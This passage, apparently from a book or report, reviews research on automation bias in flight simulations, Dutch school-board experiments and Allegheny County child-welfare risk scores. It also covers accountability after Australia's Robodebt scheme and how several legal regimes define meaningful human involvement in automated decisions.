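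Much of the early evidence on automation bias comes from simulated flying. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did the same task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments for them. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on five studies, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty undergraduates each used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the correct button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

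The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events over eight flights. In six cases it did not announce the event, and a student who also missed it made an omission error. In the other six it recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and a student who followed the recommendation made a commission error.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong recommendations, and only one of them resisted all six.

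A benefits agency makes an omission error when its software fails to flag that a man has been underpaid and no caseworker looks. A caseworker makes a commission error if she approves the café worker's false debt even though the file in front of her shows that the payments stopped in January.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability but still followed most of its wrong recommendations. On average they guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. If an agency only tells caseworkers that the software sometimes makes mistakes, the warning will probably have little effect.

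The aid improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, and those without it to 83.68. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the benefit would have disappeared once it failed on about a fifth of events. This figure is rough, because the researchers scored the unannounced events leniently (any response counted), and people might well pay more attention if an aid failed that often.

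Someone can follow a wrong recommendation for several reasons. The caseworker with the café worker's file may never open it, or she may read it and assume the tax office knows better. She may also see the January date without taking it in. More time would help in the first case, but in the second she needs to know what an annual total can't show.

Students in a laboratory might have cared less than professionals would. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, although they had been reminded that five other indicators could confirm a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They could describe the right procedure but had not followed it, which is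 a reason to be careful with interviews in which caseworkers explain how they check a result.

### Training, second reviewers and accountability

Agencies often respond to a bad error by adding a second reviewer or an instruction to check. Skitka tested both measures, along with training, in another experiment with the same flight task. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. Half received the word "Verify" with every recommendation. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid against the instruments, and a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check, and was taught that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what the two kinds of error are, and how to avoid them.

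Neither a second person nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference to either kind of error. Training did reduce commission errors. Students who had learned about the errors followed 43% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 64% for those who had only been told that they could check. Those who were simply instructed to check followed 55%, which was not significantly different from 64%. None of the training reduced omission errors.

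The co-pilots also had to work through a sheet of multiplication problems, which may be why they helped so little. But second reviewers in a benefits agency usually have other work. The result also fits what Lichtner and colleagues saw in the hospital, where staff left the questioning to one another.

Omission errors may be harder to reduce through training because nothing on the screen prompts a check. A caseworker who has learned to distrust debt notices will check the next one more carefully, but she gets no notice when someone has been underpaid. She would find the underpayment only by examining cases that the software had passed as normal.

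Accountability is another possible remedy. A sequel to the 1999 experiment, published by the same three researchers in 2000, tested whether people make fewer of these errors when they have to answer for their performance. Accountability reduced errors of both kinds, according to a master's thesis that reviews this research, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019).

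A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

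The result was different with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots may already feel so responsible for their aircraft that an experimenter can't make them feel much more so. If so, accountability might have more effect on a caseworker who sees decisions as the computer's than on one who already sees them as her own, though none of these experiments tested that.

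Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people's work with automation. In these studies, the experimenter was present and acted as an authority figure, and nobody knew how long the effect would last. Wilkins tried to remove the authority figure in an experiment with 40 people playing a computer game. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources with the automated player and got different scores, which suggests that accountability can work without a supervisor in the room. But the experiment did not measure whether anyone noticed errors.

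What people expect to answer for also matters. Wilkins cites a review of research on accountability between people, which found that accountability was most useful when people knew before deciding that they would be questioned, but did not know the questioner's views. A caseworker usually does know those views, so if her manager has a savings target, she can prepare for his questions by approving debts.

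The laboratory studies held people accountable for how well they performed, whereas Polish job counsellors had to justify a decision only when they overrode the software.

### Dutch decisions about teachers

In the flight experiments, people compared a computer's recommendation with instruments that were always right. Public officials more often have to weigh a score against somebody's opinion. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three survey experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people defer more to such a score when it comes from an algorithm.

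Participants played school board members who could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. The scores and evaluations always conflicted. The teacher with the lowest score had a good or mixed evaluation, and the one with the worst evaluation had a higher score. The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the other half that consultants had. They told both groups that the scores were 95% accurate.

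The first two studies used members of the public, which is reasonable because Dutch school boards can include parents and other volunteers. The third used civil servants from several levels of government. In the second and third studies, the teacher with the lowest score sometimes had a Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. The table shows how many participants followed the score and let that teacher go.

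| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from consultants | Teacher with a Dutch name | Teacher with a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | Not compared | Not compared |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

(The comparison by name includes only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second study and 1,203 in the third.)

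In the first two studies, people followed the algorithm and the consultants about equally often. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. None of the studies showed a general tendency to prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Pooling the first two studies would probably have revealed a difference of about five percentage points, but could easily have missed a two-point difference.

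This tests a narrower idea of automation bias than the flight experiments did. The two columns would still match if people trusted all numerical advice too much, whoever produced it. But people did not show this general overtrust either, because only about one in nine members of the public followed the score at all.

It is less clear that participants were right to reject the score. The researchers invented the teachers, so there is no fact about which of them would have performed best. If a score predicts performance with 95% accuracy, following one personnel officer's short evaluation instead might be the worse choice. The experiments therefore measure how readily people defer, but they don't measure how well people detect errors.

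Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person. In the second study, participants were more likely to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan name. About 47 of 383 participants did so when the name was Moroccan, compared with about 35 of 409 when it was not. The researchers had predicted the direction of this effect and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.042. The more usual two-sided test gives 0.083, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

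The third study found the opposite effect. Civil servants were less likely to act on a low score if the teacher had a Moroccan name. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination, which is plausible, since many mentioned it unprompted. The scandal may also explain why they avoided the algorithm. Among civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was small and not significant. But a government-owned panel had invited the civil servants, and some may have given the answer they thought an official should give.

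The evidence for a stereotype effect is weak, because the effect barely appeared in the first study and reversed in the second. The second study is even weaker evidence about algorithms in particular. The teacher's name changed the result by only one percentage point when the score came from an algorithm and by nearly seven when it came from consultants, although the difference between the two was not significant.

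Records of real decisions give more reason for concern. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a study by Stevenson, which found that judges were more likely to accept a low score for white defendants and to override a similar score for Black defendants. Court records can't fully establish why, because judges may have known things about defendants that the records leave out. But this pattern would make review harmful even if the scores were fair, and an overall override rate would not reveal the disparity.

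### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

When someone calls the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016, the county began giving call workers a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the family's administrative records. It later discovered that the software had miscalculated some of the scores.

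*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies how call workers respond to wrong scores. Showing them wrong scores deliberately would have been unethical, so the study used a fault that had already occurred. Some database queries had returned zero when they should have returned something else, so a parent with a history of child welfare cases might count as having none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off.

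They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the one the call worker had seen. Suppose two families both had a displayed score of 12, but the correct score for one was 18. A call worker who only followed the display would treat them alike. If call workers investigated families with the higher correct score more often, they must have been responding to something other than the displayed score.

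The study covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. It left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, because call workers had no choice about those.

Call workers used the scores. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after the county introduced the tool, but afterwards their choices matched the scores more closely. For families whose correct score was in the highest range, the share they screened in rose from 58% to 71%.

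Call workers also departed from the scores when these were wrong. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigations that followed suggest that this was good judgement. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in this range.

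Call workers did less well with scores that were too high. A very high score gave the family a "mandatory" label, so a call worker needed a supervisor's approval to screen out the report. When the label was a mistake, the family still faced an investigation 57% of the time.

The other 43% probably overstates how often staff detected the mistake. Call workers and supervisors rejected 34% of all the mandatory labels they saw, including correct ones, because the score was only one of the things they had to consider. The mistake itself therefore seems to have raised the rejection rate by about nine percentage points, or slightly more, since the 34% already includes the mistaken labels.

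The corrected score is the model's prediction from correct records, and it can still be wrong about a family. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that call workers' decisions agreed better with the corrected scores than with the scores on their screens. A call worker could produce this result without suspecting a fault. If the caller described something alarming and the old case files supported it, she might send a social worker whatever the score was.

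Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory label, the displayed score made almost no difference to the share that call workers screened in, even when that score was more than 12 points too low. This makes it hard to explain why call workers screened in so many more of these families once the tool arrived. Large errors in the scores were rare, so the estimates for these families may be imprecise. The tool may also have made call workers consult the records more carefully in general.

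De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked for racial differences in how call workers used the tool and did not find the Kentucky pattern. Among families whose correct score was in the mandatory range, call workers investigated more reports about both Black and white children after the tool came into use, with a slightly larger increase for white children.

They suggest several reasons why call workers coped so well. The workers heard the call and could open the administrative records, which still contained the correct history. They had learned the job before the score existed, and they were free to disagree with it. Of the five conditions for mindful involvement, they had information, competence and at least some authority.

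Call workers had little feedback about the software because the screen showed a score without its inputs. A call worker could see that a 12 looked low for a family she knew, but not that the program had counted the family's previous cases as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues think call workers might have found the fault if they had seen the inputs, but worry that they would then have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped reading the records. Correcting individual decisions did not fix the scores of later families whose records the program misread.

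### Reading an override rate

Call workers and supervisors in Allegheny County rejected 34% of mandatory labels, whereas Polish job counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. This difference does not necessarily mean that the Allegheny staff paid far more attention, because their figure covers only the highest-risk cases and the Polish figure covers every case. The Allegheny score was also one consideration among several, while the Polish profile was itself the decision.

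An override rate combines three things that an agency would need to know separately. Using the symbols of the earlier error model, e is the share of results that are wrong, d is the detection rate and f is the share of correct results that staff wrongly change. If staff review everything, the override rate is

e·d + (1 − e)·f.

Many different combinations give the same total. The table shows two hypothetical offices that each review 10,000 results and override 200 of them.

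| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results from the software | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong results that staff correct | 180 | 120 |
| Correct results that staff wrongly change | 20 | 80 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 6% |
| Wrong results after review | 40 | 1,960 |

The two offices look the same to anyone who sees only the override rate, and a manager at the second could cite that rate as proof that the software works.

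High override rates can also mislead, because some overrides may have replaced correct results with wrong ones. A falling rate may mean that programmers have fixed the errors or that staff have stopped looking for them.

To tell these possibilities apart, an agency needs some cases where it knows the right answer. The Allegheny fault accidentally provided something close to this. An agency could deliberately put test cases with known errors in caseworkers' queues and remove them before any letter goes out.

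Suppose an agency plants 50 false debts and caseworkers catch 15. The detection rate is 30%, but with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%. This is too imprecise to compare two offices with similar detection rates, but it would easily distinguish the offices in the table. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If all 50 are spelling mistakes, the test won't measure how well caseworkers detect false averaging. Caseworkers who know about the test may also check more carefully than usual, which would make the estimate too high but might be good for claimants.

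### Why people notice more errors in some settings

Students followed 65% of wrong recommendations in the flight simulator, while about 11% of Dutch citizens followed a score that conflicted with other evidence. These shares measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. The table compares the settings, but its last column is not a ranking for the same reason.

| People | Other evidence | Was there a known right answer? | How often they followed the software |
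|---|---|---|---|
| Student pilots | Gauges and map to monitor while steering | Yes | 65% of wrong recommendations |
| Dutch citizens on a mock school board | A written evaluation beside the score | No | About 11% of low scores from an algorithm |
| Allegheny call workers | The call and the family's records | Only a corrected score | 57% of mistaken mandatory labels |
| Polish job counsellors | A short interview | No | More than 99% of all profiles |

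Much of the difference in error detection seems to come from how easily people could see the other evidence. The Dutch participants had the score and the evaluation side by side in a table, so the conflict was hard to miss, while the student pilots had to look away from the target to check a gauge. Most software in benefits agencies is probably closer to the flight simulator, because the caseworker sees a debt on one screen and has to open another system or call an employer to check it.

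Workload makes this worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complicated tasks increased people's reliance on decision software. The students were kept busy with a joystick throughout each flight. In Poland, the average interview lasted about five minutes. The Dutch participants made one decision with no time limit, so we can infer little from their results about how someone would handle the eightieth case of the day.

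The kind of task also matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that much of the research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether an engine is on fire. When software makes predictions about people, researchers have more often found algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard an algorithm after seeing that it can make mistakes, even if it predicts better than people do. Most of us are more used to disagreeing about who will make a good teacher than to disputing a figure that looks like a measurement.

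On this account, a debt is more like an engine fire than a teacher's prospects, because whether the café worker owes $5,525 is a question of fact and the figure looks like a measurement. The reassuring results from the Netherlands and Allegheny County may therefore apply less to debts than to risk scores.

Having more at stake does not reliably make people check. The call workers' decisions affected real children, which may have made them careful. But the professional pilots who shut down an engine on a false warning knew how serious a fire would be, and in their case the seriousness may have been what made them act before checking. (They were also in a simulator, where nobody could die.)

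People may be more likely to catch the errors they fear most. The call workers were better at correcting scores that were too low, which could have left a child in danger, than scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges were more likely to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and tended to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Two studies can't establish a general rule, but if caseworkers hear mostly about fraud, they might get good at noticing debts that are too small while often missing debts that nobody owes.

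Experience with the software could increase or reduce officials' deference to it. The Dutch citizens saw the teacher score only once, so they could not learn whether it was reliable. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could grow as officials get used to algorithms that perform well, as pilots did with theirs. Someone who has approved 500 correct debts in a row has learned that checking is a waste of time, but checking is needed when the software makes an error.

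None of these experiments used advice from a language model, which can give reasons for whatever it recommends. Those reasons might help a caseworker find the mistake, but De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which explanations misled people, or helped them understand how a system worked without helping them judge whether its output was correct. A fluent paragraph explaining why the café worker owes $5,525 could easily be more persuasive than the figure alone, even though the wages still have no dates. An experiment to test this would need to include some wrong explanations and give caseworkers access to the payslips.

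The best results in this research come from people who could do the job without the software. Allegheny's records end only 16 months after the score was introduced, when many call workers had years of practice deciding without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers who start later will do as well. New employees may have the same records and authority, but they will have seen a score for every family since their first day.

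## Who answers for an automated decision: evidence from inquiries and law

The café worker who gets a false debt of $5,525 wants to know how the agency arrived at the figure, and she wants the debt cancelled. She may also want the agency to answer questions from someone with the power to judge it, and may think that whoever was responsible should lose money, rank or a job.

Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must explain a decision, answer questions about it and face consequences. Correcting the decision is not strictly part of accountability, though it is often what people want most. Explanation and correction can occur separately, as when an agency cancels a debt without explaining it or explains a debt well but still collects it.

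### How redesign separates the parts

A caseworker who has investigated a case can usually explain the result. After a redesign like Robodebt's, recipients who phone speak to staff who did not make the decision, and they never meet the people who designed the calculation. Now To Love's *A fraudulent $28,000 debt cost Jenny's son his life* describes how Jenny Miller and her son, Rhys Cauzzo, went to a Centrelink office in 2016 to ask about debts totalling A$28,000. She says staff had instructions not to discuss debt notices and would not tell them how Centrelink had calculated the amount. Cauzzo took his own life in January 2017. This is one family's account, but it is consistent with the union's evidence that staff often could not explain the debts.

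Answering for a decision requires somebody who can ask questions and pass judgement, such as a court, an ombudsman or a parliament. Agencies have some influence over who gets to ask. In February 2017, Human Services hired the consulting firm PwC to review the online system. PwC had almost finished a written report when the department decided it did not want one. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that the department probably feared a leak or a freedom of information request. The department still told the minister about PwC's criticisms, but in a slide presentation that Cabinet secrecy was likely to protect, and so avoided public questions about them.

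An agency can even correct a decision to avoid answering for it, as Human Services did when it reduced Masterton's debt to zero before a court could rule on averaging. This was good for her, but it delayed a ruling for everyone else with an averaged debt.

Consequences are hardest to assign when the important choices were made long ago. If a caseworker ignores a payslip, her supervisor can find out whose case it was. But averaging became the default through choices that officials in two departments made over several months, and many of them had left the public service by the time anyone investigated.

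### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult to say who is responsible for the outcome. Automation adds programmers, data suppliers and contractors to the people involved.

In Robodebt, officials relied on one another's assurances. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, said that Human Services had assured her in 2015 that the scheme would not use averaging. In 2017, Social Services told the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman published a report with a letter from the head of Social Services attached. Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that when she read the report she "felt the issue had been addressed and resolved". Each of them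 could point to somebody else who had apparently checked, but none of these assurances was an independent legal opinion.

The opposite mistake is to blame one person, and the wrong one. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over the system takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where the autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to recover the aircraft. Public discussion focused much more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had shaped the situation they suddenly had to take over.

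Redesigning a process can unintentionally leave someone answerable for a decision she had little control over. Suppose an agency gives a caseworker three minutes to approve each debt and shows her only the total. If a newspaper later finds a false debt, the agency's log will contain her name and the time she pressed the button. An aged care assessor is in a similar position when a family complains to her about a funding level she has to deliver but cannot change.

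Robodebt fits Elish's concept only partly. Caseworkers had to face angry recipients, and the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that very senior leaders blamed their peers, their own leaders and, "most disappointingly", their junior staff. But the formal process did not shift the blame to junior staff, and the findings name only senior people.

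### What the inquiries found about named officials

The Royal Commission published its report in July 2023, except for a sealed chapter that referred individuals for further investigation. According to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023), referrals went to the anti-corruption commission, the public service commission, the federal police and the president of the law society in Canberra. The government released the sealed chapter in March 2026, after the anti-corruption commission finished its work.

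The table includes the six people whom the Royal Commission referred to the anti-corruption commission, and Renée Leon, whom the conduct inquiry investigated separately.

| Person and role | What the Royal Commission referred | Conduct inquiry (2024) | Anti-corruption commission (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Misleading Cabinet | No named finding | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services |
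| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misleading the Ombudsman | No named finding | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, Social Services | Misleading the Ombudsman | No named finding | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonesty about legal advice | No named finding | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, head of Human Services until 2017 | Misleading Cabinet, halting a request for legal advice, and stopping the PwC report | 12 breaches, but none of these three allegations substantiated | No corrupt conduct |
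| Scott Morrison, social services minister in 2015 | Possible knowledge that Cabinet was being misled | Outside its scope | No corrupt conduct |
| Renée Leon, head of Human Services from 2017 | Not among the six | 13 breaches | Not investigated |

The results differ partly because the bodies applied different tests. The conduct inquiry could find a breach if an official had been careless. The anti-corruption commission needed to find dishonesty or a breach of public trust, and it was less willing than the Royal Commission to infer what somebody knew from what they should have known.

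Musolino's case shows the difference. In 2018 she told Leon, her new department head, that a longstanding legal principle entitled officials to rely on the best evidence available, but no such principle exists. The Royal Commission reasoned that an experienced lawyer must have known this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she had taken the statement from her department's specialist lawyers and believed it, and noted that Leon, also an experienced government lawyer, had not spotted the mistake.

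The mistake matters for anyone who gets a letter about a suspected debt. Robodebt's software treated refusing a benefit and reducing one alike, but the two require different evidence. Officials usually have no general duty to look for evidence, so they can refuse an application for a benefit if the applicant has not shown that she qualifies. To reduce a benefit, an official needs material that rationally shows the person was not entitled to it. If the café worker never replies to the letter, the official still lacks that material.

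Withnell had told officials at Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that it would. The Commission was not satisfied that he also meant to mislead Cabinet, because colleagues may have persuaded him by then that the scheme needed no new law. Wilson left the 2014 legal advice out of a response to the Ombudsman, then told him, in effect, that Human Services had changed the plan after Social Services raised concerns and that the advice was about a different proposal.

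The Commission did not believe that Morrison should have noticed the problem. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, and ministers relied on departments to say whether a measure required legislation. Morrison welcomed this conclusion and told AAP News that he had relied on incorrect departmental advice. His position is a reasonable defence against an accusation of dishonesty, but it is less satisfactory as an account of ministerial responsibility, since a minister who only has to trust his department can be held responsible for little of what it does.

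Campbell's case shows why clearing someone of misconduct does not settle whether they did their job. The Royal Commission concluded that she had told staff to stop working on a request for outside legal advice in January 2017. The Commission that later investigated her found no direct evidence of this. The work had continued after she returned from leave, and the most likely explanation was that her deputy, Malisa Golightly, had decided not to "scare the horses". Golightly died before the Royal Commission began, so she could not give her account.

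However, the Australian Public Service Commission found that Campbell had failed to make sure that anyone obtained legal advice. It also found that she had allowed a culture that kept staff from properly considering problems with the scheme, and had caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate.

The number of breaches is a poor way to rank people. The inquiry upheld six allegations against Campbell and four against Leon, but Leon has one more breach. A single allegation could involve breaches of several rules, and some of hers included the rules on honesty and misleading information. She had told the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". Leon was also in charge when the government finally obtained the Solicitor-General's advice and ended averaging.

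### Consequences by December 2026

The conduct inquiry considered 16 people and found that 12 of them had breached the code of conduct 97 times in all. Forty-two of the breaches concerned care and diligence, 38 concerned public service values and reputation, ten concerned honesty and integrity, and seven concerned false or misleading information. The Commission named only Campbell and Leon.

The recommended penalties were reprimands for five people, fines for three, demotions for two and a pay cut for one, with some people receiving more than one. One person retired before the penalty could take effect. The Australian Public Service Commission could not punish anyone who had already left, including both former department heads, though it considered some former officials' breaches serious enough that dismissal might have been appropriate. For five years, former officials found in breach must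 disclose the finding if they apply for public service work and the agency asks.

No one responsible for Robodebt has faced criminal charges, according to Now To Love. The National Anti-Corruption Commission could compel Withnell and Wilson to testify, which made it easier to establish what had happened, but it explains that a criminal court could not use this testimony against them. Without their admissions, it did not think the remaining evidence would prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The Australian Federal Police separately investigated a claim that a witness had lied to the Royal Commission but did not find enough admissible evidence of intent, according to its *Update on Robodebt allegations*.

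In April 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided to take no action on the six referrals. After complaints, its inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge reconsidered the decision, and the investigation began in April 2025, almost two years after the referrals.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) held its hearings in private because it worried that public hearings might prejudice a trial or unfairly damage reputations. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that the equivalent body in New South Wales has questioned politicians in public and that courts later convicted some of them. People who had received false debts could not watch officials answer questions and had to rely on the commission's judgement about who was telling the truth,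 though private hearings may well produce franker testimony.

Centrelink took A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. In Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), she called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

The state has done more to compensate people than to punish officials. About 125,000 people stand to receive further compensation, and the government planned a law to exempt the payments from tax and benefit income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Taxpayers fund this compensation, which does not depend on identifying which official was at fault.

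### Automation or withheld legal advice?

The findings against named officials suggest that responsibility for Robodebt was lost mainly because people withheld, distorted or failed to obtain legal advice, and nobody found that the software had concealed anything. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks it very likely that competent independent advice in 2015 would have stopped Cabinet from approving the scheme without a change in the law, and perhaps from approving it at all.

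The omission in 2017 may have done just as much harm, because most of the scheme's reviews came after it. If the Ombudsman had received the 2014 advice with an honest account of it, he would have had a strong reason to question averaging.

But inquiries into misconduct look for people who lied or neglected their duties, so they are much less likely to reveal the effects of a process in which everyone did what their job description required. The two corruption findings concern a few conversations and letters, although the debts were issued for years.

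A legal opinion would also have protected recipients only from an unlawful calculation. If Parliament had changed the law in 2015 to allow averaging whenever someone did not reply, officials would have had nothing to hide, and the café worker would have owed A$5,525 because a letter went to her old address. The department might have answered for the policy in Parliament, but it still would have had nobody who had looked at her file and could explain why the result was sensible in her case.

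Withheld advice therefore better explains why nobody stopped the scheme, while the redesign better explains why nobody could answer for an individual debt. The two also reinforced each other. When caseworkers must establish that each debt exists, they encounter an unlawful standard of evidence in thousands of separate decisions, and some will object. Once software applies the standard automatically, the legal question comes up mainly in a few offices in Canberra, where a handful of people can conceal it.

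According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a further cause, which belongs to neither side, was that the compliance staff who developed the scheme were profoundly ignorant of social security law, did not properly involve their own lawyers, and worked to an unrealistic timetable. They redesigned how officials decide whether a debt exists without knowing what the law required officials to establish.

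### What the law counts as human involvement

Courts and legislators usually consider human involvement to settle narrower questions, such as whether a decision exists or whether someone has a right to object to it. Their tests require much less than mindful involvement.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office had sent a taxpayer a letter stating a lump sum that apparently included the interest he owed. An officer had entered details into a program that produced the letter from a template. The taxpayer paid, but the tax office later told him that he still owed interest. The Full Federal Court held, by two votes to one, that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest. The majority reasoned that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it, and no one had reached the conclusion that the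 letter seemed to contain.

The result was awkward for accountability, because the lack of human thought meant the agency was not bound by its own letter. Justice Kerr, who dissented, warned that automated decisions were becoming common and that the law had to take account of this. Parliament can avoid the problem in particular areas. Australia's social security law, for instance, lets the head of the department arrange for a computer program to make decisions and treats them as the department head's own, so the head is legally responsible for all of them, including those that no one has thought about.

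Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions include decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, which is the exception a benefits agency is most likely to rely on. European regulators have advised that token human involvement does not count. The person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

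In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of an automated process. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to public agencies that use profiles like the one Polish counsellors accepted in more than 99% of cases. But showing that someone relies on a score does not establish whether they check it.

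The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which is almost the same phrase as the study of Robodebt uses. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define how much time, information or authority makes involvement meaningful, and it lets a minister specify cases that do or do not qualify. It also allows more solely automated decisions than before, provided that people can get information, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Robodebt offered recipients some version of most of these safeguards, at least formally.

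Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is the most detailed of these provisions. It covers high-risk systems, which include those that decide on public benefits. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

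These duties do not apply yet, because in 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They would probably never apply to a program like Robodebt's, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. An agency could divide annual income by 26, as Robodebt did, without any of the oversight the Act would require for a machine-learning model.

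| Legal test | Information | Time | Competence | Authority | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pintarich* | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Someone must reach the conclusion | Not specified |
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | All relevant data | Not specified | Required | Required | Not specified |
| SCHUFA judgment | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Depends on how strongly the decision-maker relies on the score | Not specified |
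| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Perhaps implied by "meaningful" | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | Perhaps part of "support" | Required | Required | Mainly from user to supplier |

None of these tests clearly requires agencies to give caseworkers enough time for each case or to inform them which of their decisions turned out to be wrong. An agency could assign 120 cases a day to a well-trained official with full access to each file and the power to override the automated decision, and still have a fair argument that it had complied.

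Australia does not yet have a general test of this kind. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for ADM, with clear routes to review, plain-language explanations and independent scrutiny of the algorithms. It also wanted a body to monitor and audit such systems. Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*, say the government accepted all of the Commission's recommendations at least in principle. The government consulted on a framework in late 2024, but in March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

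In 2024 Parliament passed a narrower duty, which applies from 10 December 2026. Agencies must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information those programs use. This may help a journalist or a welfare lawyer discover that a program exists, but it does not require anyone to explain the café worker's debt to her.

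### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

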